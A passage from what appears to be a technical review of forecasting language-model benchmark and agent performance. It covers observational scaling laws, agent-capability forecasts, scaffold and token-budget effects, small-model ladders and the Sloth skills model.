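Researchers who already know the test results can adjust their method, even without meaning to, until it fits them. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024. For word unscrambling, for example, the formula was

logit of accuracy = 6.74 × PC-1 − 3.22 × PC-2 − 1.37 × PC-3 − 4.93

That September they applied the formulas to 20 models from eight families, all released in the meantime. The forecasts for the emergent tasks remained accurate, including for Llama-3.1-405B, the largest open model of the time. On GSM8K, the forecasts for few-shot prompting without reasoning were somewhat inaccurate, but still better than forecasts based on compute.

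Registration rules out adjustments after the fact, but it doesn't make the new models very different from the old ones. Llama-3.1, Qwen2, Gemma-2 and Yi-1.5 come from developers with earlier families in the pool, and probably share much of their data and methods with those earlier models.

Ruan and colleagues also fitted new curves for three harder benchmarks, GPQA, MATH and BIG-Bench Hard, and again predicted the larger models' performance better than they could from compute. They left out IFEval, which tests instruction following, a skill that post-training is meant to improve. The existing open models scored too low on it to fit a curve.

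### Choosing a small set of models

Anyone who wants a curve for a new target has to run that target on every model in the pool, which can be expensive. Ruan and colleagues looked for a smaller set that would do almost as well, using a criterion from the statistics of experimental design called V-optimality. They minimize

trace(SᵀS × (S_MᵀS_M)⁻¹)

where S is now the table of capability vectors for all models, S_M is the same table for the chosen models only, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is proportional to the expected error of a linear regression fitted to the chosen models.

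With a single capability, the formula is the sum of the squared scores of all the models divided by the sum for the chosen models. If we can test only two of the four invented models, choosing A and D gives 0.166 / 0.150, or 1.1, while choosing B and C gives 10.4. B and C are so close together that a small measurement error in either would tilt the line a lot, whereas the same error in A or D would tilt it much less. The criterion depends only on S, so we can choose the models before running the target on any of them.

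To choose a smaller set of models, Ruan and colleagues kept or dropped whole families and always kept Llama-2. On the GSM8K tasks, curves fitted to 12 of the 47 weaker models chosen this way came close to those fitted to all 47. Curves fitted to randomly chosen models were much worse, even with 16 models. For future studies limited to 12 models, they recommend three sizes of Llama-2, two of Llama-3, three of DeepSeek-Coder and four of Falcon, which cover a wide range of capabilities because they include strong, weak and code-trained models. This list dates from 2024 and doesn't cover the capability profiles of newer reasoning models.

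### Models in one family are not independent

Models in the same family share training data, architecture and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so they share peculiarities too. If one Pythia model does unusually badly on Persian, the other seven probably will too. The 47 models in the fit come from only 15 families, and two of these, Pythia and OPT, supply eight models each. The usual regression formulas for confidence intervals treat each model as independent evidence, so the intervals are likely to be too narrow.

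The same problem makes the test easier. By Ruan and colleagues' compute figures, 17 of the 30 stronger models have a smaller model from the same family in the fit. For example, the fit includes Llama-2 7B, and the test includes Llama-2 13B and 70B. The other 13 come from families such as Yi and Llama-3 that are entirely in the test set, although four of them are CodeLlama models, which Meta made by continuing to train Llama-2. Ruan and colleagues report one error for all 30.

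A larger pool of models doesn't necessarily help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) tested the method on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard and 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. For each task, Kearns calculated five principal components from the other 18, fitted a curve to the lowest 80% of the scores and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, measured on logits, was 1.47. Predictions from parameter count had an error of 3.56 and did worse on all 19 tasks. But Kearns, unlike Ilić and Gignac, did not remove near-copies from the leaderboard, so many of the test models probably had close relatives among the models used to fit the curve.

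Kearns argues that PC-1 is mostly a stand-in for model size, since it explained at least 73% of the variance in every fit and, in a typical one, followed the logarithm of the parameter count with an R² of 0.53. Model size can't be the whole explanation, because S predicted the held-out scores much better than size did. Kearns's alternative, which treats size as a cause of capabilities and allows for measurement error, reduced the average error to 1.16. The reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

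### Contamination and uneven scaling

Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions don't allow for contamination, which happens when a model sees benchmark questions and answers during training. Suppose the invented model B had memorized the maths test and scored 0.90 on it instead of 0.42. Its S would rise from −0.09 to 0.19, and the forecast for the harder test would rise from 15% to 63%, although B would be no better at anything else. Contamination of the target benchmark instead makes a model score above its forecast. If developers leak the same benchmarks into many models' training data, the fit can adjust to the inflated scores, and its forecast for the first uncontaminated model will then be wrong.

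The compute equation also assumes that one slope and one intercept describe a whole family, which may not hold because developers often change the training data along with model size. The three smallest Qwen1.5 models trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, the next three on 4 trillion and the largest on 3 trillion. When Ruan and colleagues used compute to extrapolate within one family, they usually needed at least five models. Even then, for each of Qwen1.5 and OPT, the forecast was accurate on one task and poor on another.

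Uneven scaling mainly affects equivalent compute and forecasts for models that don't exist yet. It affects forecasts from benchmark scores less, because those forecasts don't use the compute equation.

Some evidence suggests that data from some model families can help predict how others scale. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, collected results for 485 pretrained models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws. Families scaled differently, but often similarly enough to predict a new family's scaling from one of its models and estimates from other families. They also found that models trained in the same way from different random starting points varied a good deal, so relying on one small model from a family can be misleading.

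### Leaving out a whole family

The natural test is to leave out one model family at a time. We remove every Llama-2 model from the pool, calculate the PCA weights and the curve from the remaining 20 families, and predict the behavior of all the Llama-2 models. We then do the same for each of the other families. The average error shows how well the method would do on models from a developer whose models weren't in the fit. Removing one model at a time doesn't show this, because Llama-2 13B is easy to predict when 7B and 70B are still in the fit.

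*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) tests a scaling law that describes performance through a few underlying skills. The fit leaves out the test models and their entire families. The average errors were similar to those of Sloth, another skill-based scaling law, and slightly larger than those of a simple formula based on compute with a separate intercept for each family. The comparison with that formula is hard to interpret because it isn't obvious what intercept to use for a family missing from the fit. The test doesn't include the curves of Ruan and colleagues, for which the best evidence on unseen families is still the 13 models without a sibling in the fit and the few new families among the 20 later models.

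A split by release date is less strict but closer to how people would use a forecast. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* applies this split to 27 models released between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.1, predicting each from models released before it. Its method accepts any subset of benchmarks, whereas Ruan and colleagues' method needs nearly complete scores on a fixed set. It describes each model by an overall level and two other numbers, similar to their three components.

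The typical error on the new model's scores was 9.2 percentage points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the known scores count as predictions with zero error. Earlier models from the same developer also stay in the fit, so the result applies more to the next release from a developer already in the data than to the first release from a new one.

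## Can simple benchmarks predict performance on agent tasks?

Most of the tests in the previous section have short answers, while an agent task can take dozens of steps. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to repair a software project so that its tests pass. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of $350 to $500 for testing a single agent on this benchmark. Multiple-choice quizzes are much cheaper, so developers would benefit from using them to forecast agent performance if the forecasts were accurate enough.

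### Predicting GPT-4 from weaker models

Ruan and colleagues tried to predict two measures of agent performance: AgentBench's overall score, which is a weighted average across its tasks, and AgentBoard's average success rate. They took the agent scores from the public leaderboards. They list 27 instruction-tuned models, from the weak open model Dolly to GPT-4. They collected these models' scores on seven of their eight usual benchmarks, leaving out the multilingual one, and calculated three principal components from them.

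OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose training compute, so Ruan and colleagues could not hold out the models trained with the most compute. Instead, they held out the top-scoring 10% of models on each agent benchmark, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The curve fitted to the other models predicted the held-out scores accurately, even though the models used for the fit scored more than 10% lower.

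This is a long extrapolation tested on only one or two held-out models. The curve has up to five fitted parameters, and so few models can land close to it partly by luck. Ruan and colleagues varied the cutoff between weak and strong models for their other tasks but not for the agent tasks, because they had too few data points.

HumanEval, the programming benchmark, has the largest fitted weight. MMLU also matters on AgentBench, and GSM8K on AgentBoard. Programming skill plausibly helps agents, since many agent tasks involve writing commands. But HumanEval scores also vary more across these models than scores on the other benchmarks, from 0% for Dolly to 90% for one version of GPT-4, and PCA on unscaled scores gives more weight to benchmarks with a wide spread. So we can't tell from the weights alone whether better programming would make a better agent.

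Ruan and colleagues write that agent performance is predictable from "base model capabilities", but they forecast from one set of tasks to another using the instruction-tuned models' own scores, which post-training had already changed. For example, WizardLM 13B and Meta's Llama-2-Chat 13B both started from the Llama-2 13B base model, but they score 39% and 18% on HumanEval in their data. A forecast from the base model's scores would be the same for both. To forecast from the base model, developers need agent-related tests that can be run on it before post-training, such as APTBench.

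### Forecasting the best agent from a date

Ruan and colleagues' method can only predict the performance of a model that already exists and has benchmark scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) aims to predict how good the best agent will be at a future date. The researchers worked with Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and the MATS research program.

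The paper compares six methods. Two fit an S-shaped curve directly from release date or training compute to the benchmark score. The other four go through an intermediate measure of capability, either PC-1 or the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Their votes are turned into a chess-style rating, in which a 400-point lead means winning about ten comparisons for every one lost.

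Suppose the best rating in January 2025 is 1300 and has been rising by 100 points a year. The method extends a straight line through the past ratings, which gives 1400 in January 2026. If the curve fitted to existing models gives a success rate of 35% at a rating of 1300 and 69% at 1400, the forecast for January 2026 is 69%.

To test the methods on past data, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 chat models by release date and divided them into four groups. They predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. They measured the error only for frontier models, those that no earlier model (or no model with less compute) had beaten. The table shows the root mean square error in percentage points, averaged over six benchmarks.

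| Starting point | Direct | Through PC-1 | Through Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 10.5 | 19.7 |

The best method predicts PC-1 from release date, then predicts agent performance from PC-1. The same method with the Chatbot Arena rating in place of PC-1 comes second. Release date does well here because the test covers only frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the performance of all models, including weak ones, release date was the worst predictor, with an error of 14.6 points, compared with 6.8 for PC-1 and 8.0 for the rating.

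These error figures are limited because there are few frontier models and some of the test periods lasted only two months, while the forecasts reach a year or more ahead. At least one benchmark also seems to contain grading errors. On the hardest MATH problems, the data list 1% for Qwen2.5 72B and 38% for its predecessor, Qwen2 72B, which is hard to believe. Most importantly, all six benchmarks are question-answering or instruction-following tests, so the error figures don't measure how well the methods predict performance on agent tasks.

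### The forecasts for 2026

For the agent forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues used the second-best method, which relies on Chatbot Arena ratings, because nearly every leading model has a rating but many lack the scores needed for PC-1. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. For RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, they used scores that METR had measured for eight models.

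An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools and runs its commands. Pimpale and colleagues used the same simple scaffold for every model, with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. They based one forecast on these results and another on all results, including the best on public leaderboards, where developers had put much more work into their scaffolds.

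| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best public scaffolds | When the best agents reach a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

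A score of 1.0 on RE-Bench matches human experts. The forecast date for reaching it is based on METR's results, which involved little work on the scaffold. With the simple scaffold, the forecast date for reaching 90% is January 2028 on SWE-bench Verified and June 2027 on Cybench.

January 2026 has passed, so these forecasts can be compared with real scores from matching setups. The 54% forecast applies to the simple scaffold with its message and token limits. A score that a company announces using its own carefully tuned scaffold can test the 87% forecast but not the 54% one. The table contains only forecasts, and the study provides no evidence of how accurate the method is for agent tasks.

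The benchmarks can also be faulty. Ge and colleagues describe coding benchmarks whose tests fail reasonable solutions by checking for things the task description never mentions, and others whose tests accept incomplete solutions. Pimpale and colleagues assumed the maximum score on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench is 100%. If faulty tests reject correct solutions to 10% of the tasks, an honest agent can score at most about 90%, and their forecasts will be too high near the top of the curve even if agents improve as expected.

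Pimpale and colleagues' own data also show a problem with the intermediate measure. Five of their models have almost the same Chatbot Arena rating but very different results as agents:

| Model | Chatbot Arena rating | SWE-bench Verified | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1268 | 26.9% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1268 | 16.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1274 | 7.8% | 5.0% |
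| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1284 | 33.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1285 | 20.6% | 12.5% |

A model rated 17 points higher than another wins only about 52% of comparisons, so people found these models about equally good to chat with. Any smooth curve that predicts agent score from rating must give them similar scores, but the best one solved four times as many SWE-bench tasks as the worst. Such differences matter less for forecasting the best agent's score than for forecasting a particular model's, but the best agent may well come from a developer whose models do better on agent tasks than in chat.

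The Cybench forecast is also a long extrapolation. No model scored above 20% with the simple scaffold, and the method predicted 55% about a year later.

### Separating the model from its scaffold

The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This 29-point gap is bigger than the gap between any two models in the table above, so a forecast of agent performance has to specify the scaffold as well as the model.

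Ge and colleagues estimated the two contributions separately. They used a formula from educational testing that resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, but applied it to single tasks and divided the agent's ability into two parts:

chance of success = logistic(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

For example, suppose a task has a difficulty of 1 and a model has an ability of 0.5. The chance of success is logistic(−0.5), or 38%, with a basic scaffold of ability 0, and 62% with a better scaffold of ability 1. For a model with an ability of −2, the same improvement raises the chance from 5% to 12%. The better scaffold adds the same amount to every model's ability, but the gain in percentage points depends on the model.

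The two-part formula lets them combine leaderboards that have few agents in common, since the same models and scaffolds often appear across them in different combinations. It also forecasts results for combinations that nobody has tested. They checked these forecasts on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a computer terminal. They held out agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, but not together.

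Accuracy here is the probability that the formula predicts a higher chance of success for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The formula reached 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench. A baseline that predicts each task's average success rate, whatever the agent, reached 0.85 and 0.84. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from knowing which tasks are hard, but including the model and scaffold abilities improves it.

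A forecast can rank successes and failures well and still give a poor estimate of an agent's overall score. For 30 held-out combinations on SWE-bench Verified, the predicted ability was off by 0.79 on average. For a task that an agent solves half the time, an error of this size would give a forecast of 31% or 69%. Testing the agent on about ten randomly chosen tasks gives an equally good estimate, so a developer who can run a short test gains little from the forecast alone.

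Predicting results on a new agent benchmark was harder. Ge and colleagues fitted the formula to three coding benchmarks, estimated the difficulty of a fourth benchmark's tasks from their descriptions and solutions, and predicted which tasks each agent would solve. Their best predictions scored 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 on GSO, a benchmark about making software faster. A version that was also fitted to the held-out results scored 0.91 on both. If results on other coding agent benchmarks only roughly predict which tasks an agent will solve, we should not expect quiz results to predict this much better.

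The formula assumes that no scaffold suits one model better than another. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train models together with specialized scaffolds. A model trained on thousands of tasks with one file editor may do worse with another, and then it would be wrong to give a scaffold the same ability value for every model.

### How long the agent may work

Agents also do better when they can use more tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested up to 12 recent models on seven benchmarks at the UK's AI Security Institute. Each attempt could use between 5 and 100 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times more than evaluators usually allow. The models could submit many answers, and in one version of the experiment they learned whether each was correct.

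Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many fields) and Terminal-Bench kept rising well beyond the usual token budgets. Newer models usually gained more from large budgets than older ones, so a test with a small fixed budget increasingly understates progress. Pimpale and colleagues' limit of 2 million tokens is lower than any budget in this study. However, some of the gain depends on telling agents when an answer is wrong so they can try again, and agents often don't get that feedback in real work.

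*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell et al.) describes a regular pattern in recent evaluations, where the success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. If an agent solves 20% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 30% with 10 million, we would expect about 40% with 100 million.

Other studies found that larger budgets eventually stop helping. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), all models did better with larger budgets, but most stopped improving far below the limit. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a substantially larger budget made almost no difference to one unnamed model on Cybench. Older models may get stuck sooner, which would fit McFadyen and colleagues' finding about newer models, but the studies also differ in their tasks and in whether agents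 can try again.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares one long session with many independent attempts. At small token budgets, several agents improved faster by working longer than by starting over. At larger budgets the advantage reversed, so splitting the tokens among several sessions can be better. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts help most on plain questions and least on tasks where the agent works in a lasting environment, such as a software project.

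An observational scaling law for agents therefore has to hold the scaffold and the token budget constant, or include them as predictors. Otherwise, an improvement in the scaffold looks like an improvement in the model. Pimpale and colleagues suggest adding inference compute, the computation a model uses while it works, to future forecasts.

### Models trained as agents

Pimpale and colleagues based almost all their forecasts on models from a period when developers improved performance mainly through pretraining. In its summary of the study, also titled *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research notes that developers now spend more on post-training, including reinforcement learning on agent tasks. Models trained this way can make better use of a long session, so even the forecast for the best public scaffolds may be too low.

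A curve based on quiz scores has the same problem. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on thousands of software repair tasks. Its quiz scores may barely change while its SWE-bench score rises a lot, and the forecast would then be too low.

The method could still work if all developers did similar agent training, because the whole curve would shift upwards and refitting it with a few recent models would correct the forecasts. Agent tasks also require knowledge and programming skill, which simple benchmarks measure. But developers differ in how much agent training they do and which tasks they use. The second component that Epoch AI found, with its high scores for Claude models on computer-use benchmarks, suggests that one general score already misses some of this difference.

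Refitting may not be enough for the hardest tasks. Jorgensen and colleagues found that new models solve tasks that older models could not, and that it is hard to predict which ones. A short agent test can still show that a new model is better. In their study, 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive model generations apart, while the full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. To learn whether the new model can complete a particular dangerous task, a safety team would still have to run that task with a high token limit.

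## What does a ladder of small models trained for the purpose add?

The curves of Ruan and colleagues require benchmark scores from a model that already exists, and the models in their pool differ in data, architecture and training method as well as size. A developer can avoid both problems by training a ladder of small models in the same way as a planned large one. Only scale varies within the ladder, so the developer can extrapolate to the large model before training it.

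### From parameters and tokens to accuracy

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a ladder for two OLMo 2 base models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Both models already existed, so the forecasts could be checked.

The ladder has models with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Each size was trained four times, on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter, for a total of 16 models. Twenty tokens per parameter is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute, but developers now often train for much longer, and the 7B target was trained on about 570. All 16 models have the same architecture and data mixture as the targets. Training them took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOPs, less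 than 1% of the compute for the two targets.

The forecast has two steps. Bhagia and colleagues start by predicting the task loss, the same per-byte loss on the correct answer that Ettinger and colleagues used. They assume that it depends on the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

They fit A, B, α, β and E to the 16 finished models, separately for each benchmark. They then convert the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

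accuracy = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

Here a is negative, so accuracy falls as the loss rises. A partly trained model also has a loss and an accuracy, so they could fit this curve to about 1,400 checkpoints saved during training. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, because the small models never get near the top of the curve.

For MMLU, the fitted formulas are L = 38.07 / N^0.23 + 100.09 / D^0.24 + 0.45 and accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62))). They give these values:

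| Model | Predicted loss | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 190M parameters, 3.8 billion tokens | 1.43 | 27% |
| 1.3B parameters, 256 billion tokens | 0.94 | 39% |
| 7B parameters, 3.95 trillion tokens | 0.75 | 52% |

The real 7B model scored about 49%. Most of the gap comes from rounding in the published coefficients, since the original forecast was off by only 0.6 points.

The formula also shows why it helps to treat N and D as separate variables. Doubling either the parameters or the tokens doubles the compute, but for the 7B model, doubling the parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.03 and doubling the tokens lowers it by only 0.015. When Bhagia and colleagues used compute alone, the error in the MMLU loss for the 7B model rose from 1.3% to 4.3%.

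They also tried to predict accuracy from N and D in a single step, without the loss, but the average error was above 30 points. That formula has seven coefficients, and they could fit it only to the 16 finished models. A single step can work in other settings, though. The accurate forecasts in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* came directly from compute, using a formula fitted only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

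### Errors by task

The table shows the error of the two-step forecast in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Questions | Error for 7B | Error for 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
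| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error is about 4 points, but it varies widely between benchmarks. On the two ARC tests, the formula overestimated the 7B model's loss by 7% and 13%, so the accuracy forecasts were too low. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% typically scores about 2 points above or below that by chance.

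Bhagia and colleagues suggest that developers can identify benchmarks that will be hard to predict by checking how much the largest ladder model's loss fluctuates over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten benchmarks, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error of the accuracy curve. But the ten include Winogrande, which they had left out of the main results because it was too noisy. Winogrande has by far the largest fluctuation and the largest error, and without it, their published figures give a correlation of only about 0.33. The fluctuation is therefore useful for identifying extreme cases, but it only weakly predicts the error on other benchmarks.

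The choice of loss also matters. Replacing the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text cut the error on ARC-Challenge for the 7B model from 10.4 points to 0.9 and lowered the average error over all eight benchmarks for both targets. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer the task loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the most questions. They could compare the two losses because they had the targets' real scores, but a developer planning a new model has to choose a loss without those scores.

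A ladder that is too small gives poor forecasts. Keeping only the smallest models, with 0.1% of the 7B target's compute, raised the MMLU error from 1.3% to about 12% of the score. Adding larger models to the ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer. The full ladder was also used to predict a 32B model that took more than 200 times as much compute as the ladder. The forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa were within 3 points, but errors were larger overall.

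All these results use the format of the planet example, in which the model never sees the answer options together. More commonly, the prompt lists the options and the model has to answer with a letter, which models can't do reliably until they have several billion parameters. The ladder models all score at chance in this format, so their scores give no trend to extrapolate. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores in this format to within 0.4 points, but they needed checkpoints from the target models themselves, up to about half of the 7B model's training and a quarter of the 13B model's. Forecasting results on tests that small models can't do at all therefore takes much more compute.

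### How small can the models be?

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the loss formula to much smaller models, with 4 to 34 million parameters, and tested it on a model with 268 million. A 4-million-parameter model trains in less than an hour on one GPU.

The main obstacle was hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. Trying 4 or 16 random settings per model size produced no usable scaling law. Trying 64 produced a visible but imprecise law, and only 256 produced an accurate one. Small models are more sensitive to these settings: 7.9% of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a developer tunes the small models badly, the errors will distort both the fitted curve and any extrapolation from it.

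Even with good tuning, Lourie and colleagues warn, small errors compound when a forecast extends far beyond the fitted models. They recommend using small models more to learn how a design scales than to predict an exact loss. They also assume that models with the same loss have the same capabilities, which earlier work supports only when the pretraining data stays the same. A developer comparing two data mixtures therefore can't rely on loss alone and has to measure benchmark performance, as Bhagia and colleagues did.

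### Sloth: borrowing from other families

A ladder doesn't use what other developers have learned. *Sloth* (short for "skills scaling laws"; Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) instead combines public scores from many model families to predict the scores of a larger model that nobody has trained yet.

Sloth assumes that a few hidden skills determine a model's scores on all benchmarks. For a benchmark with a chance score of γ,

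score = γ + (1 − γ) × σ(Λ · θ + b)

where θ is the list of the model's skills, Λ holds the benchmark's weights on those skills, b is a constant and σ is an S-shaped curve. Each skill depends on the number of parameters s and the number of training tokens t:

skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s × log t)

The three β values are the same for every family. The α value differs between families and measures how efficiently each family turns parameters and tokens into that skill. It also includes the effects of everything the formula leaves out, such as data quality and post-training.

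Suppose a developer has an 8B model and is planning a 70B model of the same family. With three skills, Sloth has to estimate only three α values for the family, and the 8B model's scores on 12 benchmarks are enough for that. The β values come from other families. The developer then enters the 70B model's parameter and token counts and gets a forecast for all 12 benchmarks. Fitting a separate curve for each benchmark would require 12 family values instead of three. Sloth usually can't give a good forecast for a new family without scores from at least one of its models.

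The data cover 30 families and 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, from two public leaderboards. Maia Polo and colleagues held out all but the smallest model in one family at a time and predicted the scores of the held-out models. The average error was similar to or lower than that of a version without shared skills, which suggests that using shared skills loses little information. Accuracy varied a lot between families. On the six benchmarks of the older leaderboard, the version with four skills had average errors from 0.9 points for the best-predicted family to about 10 for the worst.

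For the Yi-1.5 family, a compute curve that treats all families alike was off by 11.0 points on average. Giving each family its own intercept reduced the error to 2.3 points, and Sloth with four skills reduced it to 2.1. For BLOOM, the errors of the three methods were 5.3, 4.4 and 2.2 points, in the same order. So almost all of the gain for Yi-1.5 came from having data on one small model of the family, while the rest of Sloth's design mattered more for BLOOM.

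Sloth can also predict scores on tests outside the 12 benchmarks. Maia Polo and colleagues predicted the skills of Llama 3 70B without using its scores, then used those skills to predict its HumanEval score with what they call decent accuracy. For AgentBench, they had so few results that they had to drop the family values to avoid overfitting.

### Ladders and public models compared

| | Model ladder | Sloth | Observational curve |
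|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Training the small models | Training one small model, if the family is new | Running the target test on existing models |
| Needed from the planned model | Its size and token count | Its size and token count, and scores from a smaller sibling | Its own benchmark scores |
| Differences between the fitted models | Size and training length | Everything, with an efficiency value for each family | Everything, with benchmark scores as a summary |
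| Models in the main study | 16 from one family, up to 1.3B parameters | 30 families, up to 180B parameters | 77 from 21 families |
| To assess a new pretraining recipe | Train a second ladder | Train one small model | Train the full model |

The ladder is the only one of these designs that can show what caused a difference, because it lets a developer run an experiment. For example, a developer deciding whether to double the share of maths in the pretraining data can train two ladders that differ only in that share and compare their forecasts for the large model.

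Such a ladder offers this control but has a narrow range. A ladder for OLMo 2 doesn't help predict a Qwen model, and its small models are too weak for many of the most important tests. Ruan and colleagues could fit curves for agent tasks because public models include strong ones. Bhagia and colleagues argue that combining families, as Sloth does, gives less accurate forecasts for a developer working on one family, but they don't test the two methods on the same models.

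Forecasters can also learn from other developers' training runs instead of their finished models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on public checkpoints to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve from its early part. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, and it worked on families outside its training data. But the forecast needs the start of the target model's accuracy curve, so the developer must already have begun the expensive run.

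### Post-training every model in the ladder

Bhagia and colleagues use a ladder of small models to predict the scores of larger base models. To predict an assistant's scores, a developer would have to post-train all the models in the ladder with the same recipe, test them, and extrapolate from their scores.

A ladder of base models can't replace a ladder of post-trained ones. Zhang and colleagues found that on MuSR, which tests multi-step reasoning about short stories, larger post-trained models outperformed smaller ones, but larger base models had no clear advantage, so a ladder of base models would have predicted no benefit from scale. Maia Polo and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved instruction-following in every family they examined, and by much more than changing model size or tokens did, while its effects on knowledge were mixed. Their method, Sloth, therefore treats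 base and instruction-tuned versions as separate families, so forecasting a large assistant's performance requires data from a small assistant in the same family.

Shen and colleagues came closest to a complete post-trained ladder with their chess models. After identical fine-tuning, they ran reinforcement learning on models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each from several points in pretraining. Within the range they tested, the share of puzzles solved rose in a straight line with the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute C:

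score = R + B × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C₀)

R is the score at a reference amount of compute C₀, which they could predict from the pretraining loss. B is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute, and it grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. By adding an ordinary scaling law for the pretraining loss, they could estimate the result of an untried combination of model size, pretraining and reinforcement learning.

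The score has a maximum, so the straight line can't continue forever, but most of the runs stopped well before the score levelled off. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. A developer who kept the best share for a small budget would therefore use too little compute for reinforcement learning at a larger budget.

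*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a shared curve for reinforcement learning on mathematical reasoning to language models of up to 32 billion parameters, then extended it to a 72B model. The curve matched the 72B model's progress well, but only after two of the curve's parameters were adjusted to data from that model. The curve's shape carried over from the smaller models, but a developer would still have to start post-training the large model to learn the curve's level.

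Some fine-tuning on a hard task may also raise small models' accuracy above the floor, so that a developer can extrapolate from their scores. *EvoLM* (2025), a study of how training choices affect language models, cites Snell and colleagues (2024) for using this kind of targeted fine-tuning to predict abilities that emerge with scale. The aim is to predict a larger model's ability, not the effect of a developer's usual post-training recipe.

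Small models take little compute to post-train, as they do to pretrain, so compute is probably not the main obstacle to a post-trained ladder. A harder problem is that a recipe designed for a large model may not work on a small one. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its successful attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it never solves. Shen and colleagues left the hardest fifth of their puzzle categories out of their overall scores because their models rarely solved them. The developer may also have to tune the recipe separately for each size, as Lourie and colleagues did for pretraining, and then some of the difference between sizes may come from the tuning. A ladder for a disposition such as sycophancy would face the same difficulties. None of these studies post-trained a general-purpose language model ladder with a full assistant recipe of supervised fine-tuning, preference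 training and reinforcement learning at every size.

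## When does a higher base score not mean a better post-trained model?

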